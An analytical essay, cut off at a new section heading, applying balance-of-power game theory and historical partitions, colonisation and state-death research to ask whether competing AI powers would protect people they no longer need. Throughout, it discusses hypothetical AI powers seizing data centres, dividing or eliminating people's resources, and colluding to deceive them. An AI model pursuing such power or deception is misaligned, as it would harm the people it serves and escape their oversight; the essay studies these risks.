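A leading AI company that sells its models around the world resembles a sea power more than a land power like Napoleon's France. Governments and other firms would have good commercial reasons to work with it, and it would have no army at their borders to alarm them. They might not resist until it began to cut off their access or seize their data centres, and by then many of them could depend on its models.

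## Which actors survive a balance of power: the formal models

Several AI powers could hold one another in check for a long time and still divide weaker actors between them, as Poland's neighbours did in the eighteenth century. Game theorists have worked out when a weak actor survives among stronger ones. In their models, which leave out law, elections and goodwill, each actor tries first to survive and then to gather as many resources as it can. The models are therefore useful for testing whether rivalry alone would protect people whom AI-run institutions no longer needed.

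### Threats, counterthreats and essential actors

The political scientists Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook published a model of this kind in 1986, in *A Theory of the Balance of Power*, and restated it a year later in *Preventive War and the Balance of Power*. Each actor holds some amount of a single resource, which stands for both wealth and fighting strength and totals *R* across all actors. A coalition whose members together hold more than *R*/2 wins and can take what it likes from everyone else. A single actor that holds more than *R*/2 can take everything.

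A threat is a proposal by a winning coalition to redivide the resources so that its members gain and at least one outsider loses. The target can answer with a counterthreat, a different proposal meant to win over at least one of the attackers. It may offer to join that attacker against another actor, or to hand over some of its resources in return for being left alone. A counterthreat is viable if the target survives and the partner it needs has no better offer. An actor is safe if it has a viable counterthreat to every threat.

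A minimal winning coalition is a group with more than half of all resources that would lose that majority if any member left. An actor is essential if it belongs to at least one such group. By Theorem 1, no actor risks elimination if and only if every actor is essential. An essential actor can offer others a victory they could not win without it. Any coalition that wins with an inessential actor also wins without it, and the other members would do better to divide that actor's resources among themselves.

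Under Theorem 2, a division of resources is stable only if one actor holds exactly half. The others cannot beat that actor together, and they will not help it gain more, because with over half it could turn on them. If the largest actor holds less than half, some coalition can gain by threatening another actor, which has to give something up to escape. Ordeshook, Niou and Rose (1989) use "system stability" to mean that no state faces the loss of its sovereignty. "Resource stability" is more demanding because it allows shares to change only when some economies grow faster than others.

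Niou and Ordeshook give the example of five states with 120, 50, 50, 40 and 40 units. The total is 300, so a coalition needs more than 150 to win. The largest state wins with any one partner. The four smaller states also win together, with 180, but lose if any one of them leaves, because the other three have at most 140. Every state is therefore essential.

Suppose a coalition threatens one of the states with 40 units. The coalition must include the largest state, because the other three have only 140. The target can save itself by ceding 30 of its 40 units to the largest state, which then has exactly 150. The largest state accepts because its partners in a war would never let it hold more than half the total, so it could not safely gain more by fighting. The target survives, and the division stays at 150, 50, 50, 40 and 10.

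### Three AI powers and people with 5 units

This example has three AI powers, A, B and C, and people as a fourth actor with 5 units, perhaps some land and shares. The table lists every combination of AI powers under three invented distributions. Each cell gives the combination's strength without people and then with them.

| AI powers | A 40, B 35, C 20 (more than 50 wins) | A 46, B 26, C 23 (more than 50 wins) | A 92, B 52, C 46 (more than 97.5 wins) |
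|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, then 5 | 0, then 5 | 0, then 5 |
| A | 40, then 45 | 46, then 51: people make it win | 92, then 97 |
| B | 35, then 40 | 26, then 31 | 52, then 57 |
| C | 20, then 25 | 23, then 28 | 46, then 51 |
| A and B | 75, then 80 | 72, then 77 | 144, then 149 |
| A and C | 60, then 65 | 69, then 74 | 138, then 143 |
| B and C | 55, then 60 | 49, then 54: people make them win | 98, then 103 |
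| A, B and C | 95, then 100 | 95, then 100 | 190, then 195 |

If three AI powers, A, B and C, hold 40, 35 and 20 units and people hold the other 5, any two of the powers can win without people, and no single power can win even with their help. People are therefore inessential. A and B could agree to split the people's 5 units, and people would have nothing to offer them to prevent it. People also couldn't bring A up to half the total, because that would take 10 units, twice what they have.

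People might still survive by luck. If A and B threatened C first, C could cede 10 units to A. The division would then freeze at 50, 35, 10 and 5, with people's share untouched. Nobody would have acted to protect them; they would be safe because C was threatened first. Theorem 1 concerns the risk of elimination, so an actor at risk can still survive.

When A, B and C hold 46, 26 and 23 units and people hold 5, people belong to two minimal winning coalitions (those in which every member is needed to win), one with A and one with B and C together. The other two are A with B and A with C. B and C each also need either A or both of the remaining actors to win, so people have exactly the same opportunities with 5 units as B has with 26.

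People can also protect themselves by ceding units to A. Any coalition that could attack them has to include A, because B and C together have only 49 of the 100 units. If people cede 4 units, A has exactly half, and the division stays fixed at 50 for A, 26 for B, 23 for C and 1 for people, a fifth of what they had. If B or C were the target instead, it could cede the same 4 units to A, and people would keep all 5 of theirs.

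There is a quicker way to check whether people are essential. Divide the AI powers into two camps with strengths *x* and *y*, and let *p* be what people hold. People can decide the contest between the camps when

|*x* − *y*| ≤ *p*

so they are essential if at least one way of dividing the powers leaves a gap no larger than *p*. In the second distribution, A has 46 against 49 for B and C, a gap of 3. In the first, the most even division is 40 against 55, and the gap of 15 is far too wide for people with 5 units.

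The result therefore depends heavily on how strength is distributed among the rivals. Suppose a fourth AI power with 12 units joins the first distribution. A and the newcomer then have 52 units against 55 for B and C. The gap is 3, and people have become essential although their own strength has not changed. Drouvelis, Montero and Sefton (2007), in *The Paradox of New Members*, study the same effect in voting bodies, where adding a member can increase an old member's power even if the old member's votes and the decision rule stay the same. In their bargaining experiment, average earnings moved in the direction the theory predicted. This is some evidence that people playing for money respond to this kind of arithmetic, though a voting game has fixed rules and no player can seize another's votes.

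### When the rivals grow and people do not

In the table's last distribution, each AI power has doubled its resources and people have stayed at 5. The ratios among the AI powers are unchanged, so an observer who looked only at them would see no change in the balance. But A and people together now have 97 units, half a unit short of a tie, while B and C together have 98 and win without help, so people have become inessential.

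The gap between the camps grows in proportion to their size. It was 3 units at the start, so after the AI powers have grown by a factor *g* it is 3*g*, and people with 5 units remain essential only while *g* is at most 5/3. If the AI powers double every twelve months, people stop being essential in just under nine months. If they double every month, it takes about three weeks. To stay essential through the first doubling, people would need 6 units, 20% more than they have. After that, they would have to double whenever the AI powers did.

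Niou and Ordeshook's 1987 paper extends the model to actors that grow at different rates. Actors then have to consider future shares of resources as well as present ones. A state with 40% of all resources may be harmless today, but if it is on course to pass half, the others have a reason to attack while they still can. This incentive for preventive war can make a system violent even when no actor is yet strong enough to dominate.

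Growth also undermines the safety that people gained in the second distribution by ceding 4 units to A. After that transfer, A has exactly half of the total. If every AI power then grows by 1% and people do not, A has 50.5 units against 50.49 for everyone else combined, and it can take everything. B and C can foresee this, so they have a strong reason to stop people from ceding the units. They might offer people a better deal first, which would be good for people while it lasted. But B and C can also foresee that they will soon be able to beat A without help, so they have little reason to make a long-term agreement.

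Essential people would therefore do best to bargain early for something that keeps its value after they stop being essential. A share in the AI powers' growth would be better than a fixed payment if someone still honoured it later, but the model gives no reason to expect that anyone would.

### Allies who cannot trust each other

The 1986 model belongs to cooperative game theory, which analyses what coalitions can achieve but largely leaves out how members come to keep their promises. Wagner (1986), in *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power*, instead specifies the order of moves and allows every state to break its promises. He criticises the political scientist William Riker's earlier theory of coalitions for assuming, without stating it, that members can enforce their agreements.

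Wagner finds that systems of two to five states can be stable even when one state's gain is always another's loss, and that three is in one sense the most stable number. Some distributions of power bring peace as well as survival. The more stable of these are unequal, which fits the special role of a state with exactly half the power. Surprisingly, conflict of interest among the states promotes stability, whereas a greater ability to make binding agreements may reduce it.

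When two states attack a third, the victim can keep its independence partly because the attackers cannot stop each other from taking more than their share. The victim can direct its forces at one attacker, which leaves the other free to absorb its resources. The attacker doing the fighting sees its ally quickly growing into a danger, and may stop and join the victim against that ally. Wagner suggests the quarrel between the United States and the Soviet Union over the division of Germany as a possible example.

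Wagner also discusses the payment that brings one attacker up to half, which Niou and another political scientist, Robert Powell, had each pointed out to him. This works only if the other attacker cannot respond before the transfer is complete. If the other attacker can make a counter-offer, it will prefer to join the victim against the attacker trying to profit. People who wanted to buy off one AI power would therefore have to act quickly, or use the prospect of the payment to get help from the other powers.

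This mechanism would often fail to save people who have only 5 units. Suppose A and B attack them in the first distribution. Even if A takes all 5 units, it has only 45, which is not enough of a threat to make B change sides. In the second distribution, A would reach 51, so B would have to intervene.

Even in the second distribution, A and B could solve the problem with a binding agreement that gave A no more than 4 of the 5 units. AI powers may be better than states at making such agreements. *Multipolar AI is Underrated*, a Foresight Institute essay in favour of exploring futures with many AI powers, expresses hope that AI systems will be able to read each other's code to verify how the other will respond, and that this will help states and citizens cooperate. Wagner's result suggests that the same ability could remove the mistrust that protects a victim.

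Niou and Ordeshook later built their own model without enforceable agreements. In *Stability in Anarchic International Systems* (Niou and Ordeshook, 1990), they ask whether competition among self-interested states is enough for stability, or whether stability also needs the restraints of trade and international institutions. They conclude that a balance of power secures every state in at least one abstract world. The working-paper version, *Conflict and Stability in Anarchic International Systems*, compares this world to the frictionless planes of introductory physics. The result refutes the claim that anarchy must always destroy the weak, but it does not show how closely the real world, or a future world of AI powers, resembles the abstract one.

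Robert Powell's *In the shadow of power* (1999) uses three states to analyse a choice that the 1986 model treats only indirectly. When one state attacks another, the third can help the victim, join the attacker or stay out. Joining the stronger side raises its chance of being among the winners, but it may then have to bargain over the spoils with a much stronger partner. Helping the weaker side lowers its chance of winning but may put it in a better bargaining position if it does win. Özgüler's *Conflictual Peacetime International Politics* (2013) reports Powell's conclusion that states have no general tendency to balance. This counts against expecting AI powers to line up against the strongest as a matter of course. Real cases are also harder to use as tests because, as Nexon notes, realist scholars increasingly disagree about what counts as balancing.

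Weakness can make an actor more attractive as an ally. Ke reports an experiment in which players formed a coalition to win a prize and sometimes settled the split only later. In those cases, a player's strength could become a disadvantage, because partners feared how much a strong player would demand after winning. People with 5 units would not raise this fear, so an AI power might prefer them to a rival of its own size. But people should fear their stronger partners' demands, because once B and C had beaten A with their help, people would be the weak party when the winners settled the split.

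### What happens when the assumptions fail

The model measures everything in one resource that actors can hand over like money. People can hand over land and shares this way, but they can't hand over 30 years of work at once, and their labour may be worth nothing to a power that has machines. People might also hold something small that matters a great deal at a particular moment, such as physical access to the switches of a power station. Even the strength of ordinary armies is difficult to add up. Özgüler points out that a destroyer or a fighter plane can cover several borders within days or hours, while ground troops cannot, and that nuclear weapons hardly fit on the same scale.

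His own model needs only a rough estimate of the states' relative strength, and he remarks that values of 1 and 0.9 may not differ much in practice. Niou and Ordeshook's test for essential actors is much more sensitive to small errors. In the second distribution, if A had 43 units instead of 46, the gap between A and the other two would be 6, and people would be inessential. An error of less than 7% in measuring one power's strength would therefore determine whether people were safe. If AI powers kept their best systems secret, their strength would be hard to measure that accurately.

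The actors in the model also know everything about one another. Without that knowledge, people might give A too little to bring it up to half, or so much that it gained control of everything. They might also believe they were essential long after they had stopped being so. But uncertainty could also help people, since an AI power that wasn't sure it could win without them might keep them on its side in case it needed them.

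Another assumption is that the larger side always wins, but a real war between 51 units and 49 would be close to a coin toss. Suppose each side's chance of winning equals its share of the combined strength. In the second distribution, A would have a 48.4% chance fighting alone against B and C, and a 51% chance if people joined it. In the first, where people are inessential, their help would raise A's chance from 42.1% to 45%. People would be about equally useful to A in both cases, and they wouldn't decide the outcome in either.

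This removes the sharp line between essential and inessential actors. An AI power would always have some reason to want people's help, but the reason would usually be small, and doubling the number of rivals would roughly halve it. Chance does not make the powers themselves much safer, either. In one three-player model of an authoritarian regime, chance partly decides each conflict, and two players may join against the third even though both foresee turning on each other afterwards. Stability is relatively rare in this model and requires substantial differences in power among all three players, as well as conflicts whose outcomes are neither too predictable nor too random.

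The most important assumption for people is probably that eliminating an actor yields spoils. A state that conquers a province gains its farms and factories. An AI power that eliminated people would gain their land, energy and capital, but nothing from labour it didn't need. If people held little that an AI power could use, or if taking it used up more than 5 units, the powers would have no reason to attack them. Being inessential would then be less dangerous than Theorem 1 suggests.

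But the models have no move for harming people without trying to eliminate them, which an AI power can do by building over farmland or outbidding households for electricity. They also count an actor as a survivor if it has anything left. A state left with 10 of its 40 units may still be a country, but people left with 1 unit out of 5 might not be able to feed themselves.

Özgüler's model shows that survival depends heavily on what the actors are doing. In his peacetime setting, each state divides its forces among all the others, because any of them might be a threat. If no state is dominant and all are cautious and ambitious about their security, the two states in every pair direct equal forces at each other, and all states are equally insecure. This arrangement can protect even actors that are inessential in Niou and Ordeshook's sense. If A, B, C and people have 40, 35, 20 and 5 units, for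 example, A and B could direct 30 at each other, A and C 10, B and C 5, and C and people 5. No actor would then direct more force at people than people directed back at it.

People would be safe in that case because the powers were busy with one another, which is close to what advocates of rivalry hope for. But Özgüler calls the balance precarious and thinks it is harder to reach and maintain with many powers than with two. He also notes that states shift their forces drastically when war comes. If A moved even 10 units from its front with B to its front with people, people would be helpless unless B took advantage of the opening, which would depend on what B stood to gain from A's weakness.

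All these models treat people as a single actor, which overstates their ability to act together. Billions of people with different governments, employers and loyalties would have to agree on whom to support and what to give up. If two blocs held 2.5 units each in the second distribution, neither alone could give A the 4 units needed for safety. Each would also prefer that the other give up its units, since the freeze would protect both.

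### Tipping a contest between two AIs

A commenter on *Multipolar AI is Underrated* makes the most direct case that weak people could still matter. The commenter argues that there is probably a level of superintelligence that people could neither control nor defeat. But if two AIs that powerful fought each other, people could side with one of them, and their help might decide which one won.

The argument's arithmetic is sound. Suppose AI A has 49 units of power, AI B has 46 and people have 5. A beats B alone, but B and people together have 51 and beat A. People can change the outcome whenever the gap between the two AIs is no larger than the people's share. If the two AIs share 95 units and every division between them is equally likely, that happens about one time in nineteen.

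Real contests might be closer than that, since rivals of very unequal strength are less likely to fight. But people with 5 units couldn't tip the contest even if one AI had only a modest lead. If capability doubles every year, a six-month lead would make one AI about 1.4 times as strong as the other, and people would need about 16 units to tip the contest. If one AI were 64 times as strong, they would need about 92 units, nearly as much as the two AIs combined. People's share would also shrink if the AIs kept growing.

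Before any fighting starts, a close contest gives people some protection. If A seized the people's 5 units, it would have 54, more than half of everything, and B could not defend itself. B therefore has to defend people against A, whatever it thinks of them. A has to defend people against B for the same reason, since B would reach 51 with the people's units. Rivalry helps people more in this case than in any other here, and it meets the requirement that some power should gain by stopping another from harming them.

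Winning is more dangerous, because if people help B destroy A, they are left with an AI that outweighs them by 46 to 5 even before it takes any of A's units. To be safe with only two actors left, people would need half of all the units, so B would have to keep only 4 of A's 49 and give them the other 45. B might well promise this beforehand, because it needs their help and could not get more than half from any cautious partner, but nothing would make it keep the promise afterwards.

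People who can tip a contest would usually do better to prevent either AI from winning. In this example they could cede one unit to A, which would bring it to half and freeze the division at 50, 46 and 4. They could also pledge to help whichever AI the other attacked. The first arrangement would fail as soon as growth gave A more than half. The pledge would require people to change sides quickly, judge the two AIs' strength accurately and convince both that they would keep their word. The commenter suggests that AIs of unrelated design are less likely to collude in deceiving people, so people might at least learn something about each AI from the other.

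The case for picking a winner is much stronger if one of the AIs cares about people. The commenter also points out that having several leading AIs makes it more likely that at least one is well aligned, but also that at least one is badly aligned. Helping the well-aligned AI could be worth the risk even if it permanently ended the balance. People's safety would then depend on the winner's values, and on whether people had judged those values correctly while both AIs were asking for their help.

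## Balances between states and the peoples left out of them

In the formal models, rivals can settle a dispute by taking something from a weaker actor. In 1772, for example, Russia, Prussia and Austria were close to war over another matter and avoided it by dividing almost a third of Poland–Lithuania among themselves. States have balanced against one another for centuries, so their history is the longest record of who benefits from such balances. It is a weaker guide to what happens to people nobody needs, because conquerors usually wanted the labour or taxes of the people they conquered.

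### The First Partition of Poland

In the 1760s, Poland–Lithuania had about 14 million people and more land than France, but Russia effectively chose its king. A league of nobles, the Bar Confederation, rebelled against Russian control in 1768, and the resulting civil war left the country even weaker.

The crisis that led to the partition began further south, where Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire and had occupied Moldavia and Wallachia, near Austria's border. Austria considered fighting to stop Russia. Prussia, Russia's ally, had not recovered from the Seven Years' War and risked being drawn into another. Its king, Frederick the Great, therefore proposed that Russia expand into Poland instead of the Ottoman lands, and that Prussia and Austria take Polish land too. The three powers signed their treaty on 5 August 1772, and Russia later withdrew from Moldavia.

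| Power | Land taken (km²) | People | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 92,000 | 1,300,000 | 14 |
| Austria | 83,000 | 2,650,000 | 32 |
| Prussia | 36,000 | 580,000 | 16 |
| Total | 211,000 | 4,530,000 | 21 |

The powers cared about more than the area of their shares. Russia took the most land, but it was the least valuable economically, and Russia now had to share a country it had dominated alone. Austria gained the most people, along with the rich salt mines of Bochnia and Wieliczka. Prussia's small share joined East Prussia to Brandenburg and cut Poland off from the sea. This let Prussia control more than 80% of Poland's foreign trade, and the high duties it charged sped the decline of what remained of the country.

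The three powers also wanted Poland's formal consent. They occupied Warsaw and bribed deputies, and the Russian ambassador threatened to destroy the city if parliament refused. Fewer than half the usual number of deputies attended, and in September 1773 a committee of them signed over the land. The king had appealed to Western Europe for help, but no power there intervened.

The partition prevented the war that Frederick feared, although Prussia and Austria fought briefly over Bavaria six years later. Poland then tried to use its neighbours' rivalry to keep its remaining territory. It made an alliance with Prussia in 1790 and adopted a stronger constitution in 1791. When Russia invaded the next year, Prussia refused to help, and in 1793 Prussia and Russia both took more Polish land. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided the rest in 1795.

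### Compensation and the purpose of a balance

Diplomats called the principle behind the partition compensation. When one great power gained land, its rivals received something of similar value, so that none of them pulled ahead. Suppose three powers have strengths of 100, 80 and 60, and a weak neighbour has 48. If *S* is the powers' combined strength and *W* is the neighbour's, strict compensation gives a power of strength *s*

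(*s*/*S*) × *W*

The three powers absorb their neighbour entirely, receiving 20, 16 and 12 units and ending up with 120, 96 and 72. Each is 20% stronger, so their relative strength is unchanged.

Compensation can make a weak state's losses larger, just as the town on the river loses more water if all three firms take some. It can also discourage the first seizure, since a power that cares only about getting ahead of its rivals gains nothing if they take as much land as it does. But the powers of 1772 also wanted taxes, recruits and ports for their own sake. AI powers that wanted more energy or land would have a reason to expand even if their rivals expanded just as much.

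Hedley Bull's *The Anarchical Society* (1977), a classic study of order among states, treats partitions as part of how a balance of power normally works. Bull argued that a balance serves mainly to preserve the system of states by stopping any one of them from conquering the rest. Preserving the independence of a particular state comes second, and great powers have often absorbed small ones in the name of balance and compensation. He accepted that this must look brutal to a state that is sacrificed, but he also credited local balances with protecting some states from a dominant neighbour.

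Little (2014), in *Hedley Bull's The Anarchical Society*, explains why Bull still gave the balance of power a privileged place. Bull identified five institutions that sustained the European society of states, and he thought the balance of power created the conditions in which the other four (international law, diplomacy, war and the special role of the great powers) could work. A state strong enough to ignore all other states would have little reason to obey international law.

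On Bull's account, a balance can help small states indirectly, because they too benefit from law and diplomacy. Poland did not get that benefit, because the powers that might have upheld its rights gained more by dividing it. The partition still met the standard of preventing any one power from dominating the others.

### The Berlin Conference

Rivals can also agree on how to divide land that none of them holds yet. From November 1884 to February 1885, delegates from fourteen states met in Berlin to settle rules for trade and new claims in Africa. The states included the United States and the Ottoman Empire, but none from Africa south of the Sahara.

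European governments drew Africa's colonial borders mainly in separate treaties before and after the Berlin conference, though people often suppose the delegates drew most of them there. The delegates agreed on free trade in the Congo basin, free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers, and a procedure for claiming new stretches of coast. A power that made a claim had to notify the others and keep enough authority there to protect existing rights. Each rule dealt with something the signatories might otherwise have quarrelled over. Requiring authority on the coast also gave them a reason to occupy land sooner.

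No two European powers went to war over African land in the following decades, although Britain and France came close at Fashoda in 1898. By 1914, Europeans ruled or effectively controlled every African country except Ethiopia and Liberia. Ethiopia had defeated an Italian invasion in 1896, with rifles it had bought partly from Italy's rivals, so competition among Europeans did help a state that could fight.

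The signatories also promised to watch over the survival of the native peoples and to improve their moral and material condition. No signatory stood to gain much by enforcing that promise. King Leopold II of Belgium won recognition for his personal rule over the Congo, where his agents forced villagers to collect rubber and killed or mutilated many who resisted or collected too little. Many historians think the population fell by millions.

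Outside pressure eventually ended Leopold's rule. Campaigners, many of them in Britain, publicised the abuses, and the Belgian state took over the colony in 1908. Some Liverpool merchants backed the campaign because Leopold's monopolies had shut them out, despite the promise of free trade. The Congolese gained a little incidental protection from this commercial dispute, but the protection came more than twenty years after the conference and also depended on European voters and newspaper readers who were horrified by the abuses.

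### How often states die

Poland and the Congo are extreme cases, and a count of all states gives a better idea of the usual risk. In *State Death in the International System*, the political scientist Tanisha Fazal (2004) systematically studied when states disappear. Her later essay *The Return of Conquest?* defines state death as a state's formal loss of control over its foreign policy to another state. From 1816 to 1945, a state died about once every three years, when the world had about a third as many states as it has now.

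With roughly 65 states, one death every three years means that each state has about a 0.5% chance of disappearing in a given year, and about a 40% chance over a century. This fits another of Fazal's findings, that nearly half of the states on the map in 1816 no longer exist.

Buffer states, which lie between two rivals, were significantly more likely to die than other states. Fazal argues that this is because each rival fears the other will take the buffer and gain strength and a better position, and neither can credibly promise to leave it alone.

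Suppose two rivals each get a payoff of 3 if both leave the buffer alone and 1 if both rush in and divide it. If only one seizes it, that rival gets 2 and the other gets 0. Both do best when the buffer stays independent. But if a rival thinks the other will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 3*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from seizing. Holding back is better only if *q* is above one half, so two rivals who doubt each other's restraint can destroy a buffer that both would have preferred to keep.

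In Wagner's model, mistrust between two attackers can save their victim, but here mistrust between two rivals destroys the buffer between them. If AI powers could rely more on each other's promises, this would therefore protect people only if the powers preferred to leave people alone.

Knowt's *State Death in the International System*, a set of anonymous study notes on the article, gives figures for these effects. According to the notes, 50 of 202 states died, 35 of them violently. Buffer states faced about 2.4 times the risk of violent death that other states did, and the risk after 1945 was about 6% of its earlier level. These figures are second-hand, but they agree with the findings in Fazal's abstract. As a rough illustration, a state with a yearly risk of 0.5% has about a 40% chance of dying within a century. Multiplying that risk by 2.4 raises the chance to about 70%, while cutting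 the risk to 6% of its original level lowers the chance to about 3%.

Fazal found only a tenuous link between a state's power and its survival. This counts against the idea that people could protect themselves by keeping a slightly larger share of resources. It also fits the formal models, in which being essential can matter more than being strong.

Buffers might instead die because the rivals on either side often quarrel over the land between them. Lemke tests this in *How States Die*, using a broader definition of a state. His data go back to 1810 and include groups that control territory without foreign recognition, such as Somaliland, and rebels who can keep a government out of an area, as Gleditsch explains in a note on the book. In the chapter *Political Geography and the Survival of States* (2025), Lemke finds strong evidence that buffers are more likely to die, but none that territorial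 disagreements explain it. He also finds that buffers are more likely to lose wars, which contributes to their higher death rate.

A more serious problem with the usual list of states is that it leaves most of them out. The Correlates of War project, a standard source of data on states and wars, counts 23 states in 1820, all in Europe and the Americas. According to the Asian Review of Books' review of *Before Colonization*, by Charles Butcher and Ryan Griffiths, the main test for inclusion was whether both Britain and France had sent a diplomat of sufficient rank. Butcher and Griffiths count about 219 states in 1820, roughly ten times as many.

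Butcher and Griffiths's *States and their International Relations Since 1816* (2020) describes a dataset of 482 states between 1816 and 2016, up from 363 in the first version, which ended in 2011. According to Our World in Data, a state qualifies only if it has at least 10,000 people, controls its foreign relations and much of its territory, and is recognized by its peers. Some of the added states were short-lived, such as Dagestan (1834–1859) and Herat (1829–1863).

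The two lists converge around the First World War, at the height of colonisation, largely because colonial powers had absorbed so many of the states that the standard list never included. A researcher who relied on the standard list would see much of the competition among European powers but miss most of the states that disappeared as a result. Someone who judged a future balance by whether the AI powers survived could similarly overlook what happened to people.

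### The change after 1945

Fazal found that violent state death virtually ceased after 1945. Possible reasons listed in the Knowt notes include the stable rivalry between two superpowers, the rising cost of occupying a country, and a norm against taking other states' territory. Their effects are hard to separate because they all appeared at about the same time. In her 2007 book, *State Death*, Fazal stresses the norm and its American backing. She warns that conquest could become common again if American power or preferences changed.

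The United States gave up relatively little by supporting the norm of territorial integrity. By the time Woodrow Wilson championed it as president, the country had finished its westward expansion, including its seizure of Native American land. A rule can still protect others when its strongest supporter sacrifices little to uphold it, but it becomes less reliable when that supporter wants something the rule forbids.

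After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, Fazal said in E-International Relations' *Interview* that Ukraine could be seen as a buffer between Russia and NATO, the Western military alliance. She guessed that the West would have responded much more strongly if Russia had tried to take the whole country. Russia tried that in 2022, and Western governments did respond much more strongly, with weapons and heavy sanctions.

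Fazal has since become more worried about the norm against conquest. In an essay whose opening appears in RealClearWorld's *Conquest Is Back* (2025), she describes the norm as crumbling and warns that other powers may be tempted to conquer if Russia keeps pieces of Ukraine. She also notes that states never followed it consistently. Ukraine's experience suggests that a series of small seizures provokes less resistance than an attempt to take everything. AI powers that took people's land or energy gradually might therefore meet little resistance from their rivals.

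### Small states that survived

Belgium lies between France and Germany and is still a country. It broke away from the Netherlands in 1830, and five great powers guaranteed its neutrality in 1839. This kept a coast and an invasion route under a country that threatened none of them. Britain cared especially about Belgium's neutrality because it did not want another great power to hold the coast opposite its own. When France and Prussia went to war in 1870, Britain made a treaty with each of them, promising to help defend Belgium if the other invaded, and neither did.

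Germany invaded anyway in 1914. Britain entered the war, and Belgium regained its full independence in 1918. By then, German troops had killed about 6,000 civilians and deported more than 100,000 workers. The guarantee probably helped save the state, but it did not keep its people safe. State death can also be terrible for ordinary people, and *When States Die* (Valeriano and Van Benthuysen, 2012) mentions forced migration and famine among its possible consequences. But the number of surviving states is only a rough measure of how people fared.

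Switzerland had something similar to offer. France overran it in 1798, but in 1815 the great powers recognised its permanent neutrality, which kept any one of them from controlling the Alpine passes. During the Second World War, the Swiss let German and Italian goods cross the Alps by rail and sold Germany arms and financial services. They also prepared to blow up the railway tunnels if Germany invaded, so an invasion would have risked losing much of what Germany was already getting.

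Siam, now Thailand, lay between British and French colonies. In 1896, Britain and France agreed to respect the independence of its central river basin, because each would rather border Siam than the other. Siam had also opened its markets to Britain on generous terms in 1855. It still had to give up most of what is now Laos, parts of Cambodia and four Malay states, and nobody consulted the people who lived there. The kingdom survived much as a threatened actor does in Niou and Ordeshook's model, by giving up part of what it had.

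All three countries were worth more to at least one strong power intact than divided. Poland's survival was worth much less to its neighbours, because Russia already dominated it and keeping it intact gave Prussia and Austria little reassurance. People living among AI powers would also need to be worth leaving alone. Living between two AI powers would not be enough, because an empty strip of land could separate the powers just as well. Controlling something like the Alpine tunnels would be more useful, provided people could credibly threaten to destroy them and the AI powers could not quickly replace them.

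### Rivals who courted the weak

The Cold War is probably the best historical case for the hope that competition between powerful states can help weaker peoples. The United States and the Soviet Union competed for the support of newly independent states, many of which were poor and had weak armies. When the United States and Britain withdrew their offer to help pay for Egypt's Aswan High Dam in 1956, the Soviet Union later helped pay for it instead. India got one steel plant with Soviet help, another with West German help and a third with British help.

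Rival powers have also helped peoples who did not yet have a state. *Introduction for Rethinking the End of Empire* says that great powers have long aided activists and insurgents in their competitors' territories, and have played a decisive role in which new states gained recognition. Helping these outsiders weakened a competitor, so the powers had a motive to do it even when they cared little about the people they helped. The source adds that great powers have also propped up weaker empires, so this motive does not always favour people seeking independence.

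New states could offer a vote at the United Nations, a military base, raw materials or a refusal to join the other side. Some of these depended little on their people's labour. A population that AI powers did not need as workers might therefore still have bargaining power, as long as those powers were competing for something that people could give or refuse.

But the superpowers often courted governments without helping the people they governed. They armed dictators, backed coups and fought through local allies in Korea, Vietnam and Angola. Their interest could also disappear. Somalia received Soviet support until 1977 and then American support, but American aid shrank as the Cold War ended and Somalia became much less valuable to the United States. The state collapsed in 1991 after years of civil war. The end of the rivalry was only one cause, since the government had also made many enemies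 at home. Lemke describes how the collapse created a haven for criminal groups and unsettled the region for decades.

### Colonial division as a forecast for AI

A commenter in an online forum discussion about cooperation among AIs notes that European powers fought one another constantly, yet divided up much of the world among themselves more or less peacefully. The commenter imagines a Native American prophet who advises his tribe to register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the balance of power that protects European states, which would have been disastrous advice. The commenter expects AIs with different designs, goals and owners to leave people out of their deals in the same way, even if people have told them to compete.

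European powers fought over the Americas, and their rivalry helped some Native nations for a time. In the first half of the eighteenth century, the Iroquois Confederacy kept much of its independence by playing Britain and France against each other. Both empires wanted its warriors, its trade and access to its land. When France lost nearly all its North American territory in 1763, the Iroquois lost much of their bargaining power. Relying on this balance would have been reasonable for several decades, but only for peoples who had something to offer both sides.

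These cases also differ from the AI case because colonial powers usually wanted the people as well as the land. The 2.65 million people whom Austria gained in 1772 were future taxpayers and recruits. Leopold's agents needed villagers to collect rubber. This need led to much of the forced labour, but it also gave rulers some reason to keep people alive, and it sometimes gave the conquered a chance to regain self-rule. In 1916, while at war with Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary promised the Poles a kingdom, partly to recruit Polish soldiers. Poland regained full independence in 1918, after all three empires that had divided it collapsed.

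Many other states absorbed by colonial powers also regained independence, including Korea, Cambodia and Fiji, as Asian Review of Books notes. Their people had survived, and the conquerors had lost either the strength or the will to stay. AI powers that didn't need human labour would have no reason to exploit it, which would spare people some of the worst colonial abuses. But they would also have less reason to keep people alive or to compete for their support in a later war. The closest colonial parallel is probably places where settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people on it.

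Another difference is that people build AI systems, whereas Poland did not design Prussia. When the same commenter compared people to horses, a sceptic replied that horses did not build humans or bring them into a horse society where each human started out serving a particular horse. AI systems do start out serving people, and people can write the rules they work under.

The commenter replied with a story about Atlantis, an island that no army can invade from the sea. In 1500, the islanders start letting in European workers, traders and craftsmen on their own terms. Their religion lets them use European technology but forbids them to understand it or learn European languages. By 1800, Europeans outnumber them a hundred to one and run nearly the whole economy. The commenter thinks it very unlikely that the islanders would still be in control, even though the Europeans arrived gradually and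 began as servants.

The ban on learning stands for people's inability to keep up with AI research. It leaves the islanders worse off than most colonised peoples, who could in principle learn their conquerors' methods and catch up. The story is a good argument against the idea that a gradual start in a subordinate role is enough to keep people safe. It is less convincing about how AI systems are designed, because the islanders did not give the Europeans their loyalties and ambitions, while AI developers can at least try to shape their systems' goals. The commenter agrees that this is a huge advantage, but only if developers succeed at it or limit what AI systems can do.

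## When competing elites let outsiders in

Competing elites within a country have sometimes given outsiders votes, land or legal protection, unlike the powers that partitioned Poland, which settled their quarrel at the expense of a weaker neighbour. In 1867, for example, a British parliament full of landowners passed a reform that raised the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Social scientists disagree about why elites do this. The answer matters to people facing AI-run institutions because it shows what outsiders had that elites wanted or feared, and whether people would still have it.

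### The vote as a promise

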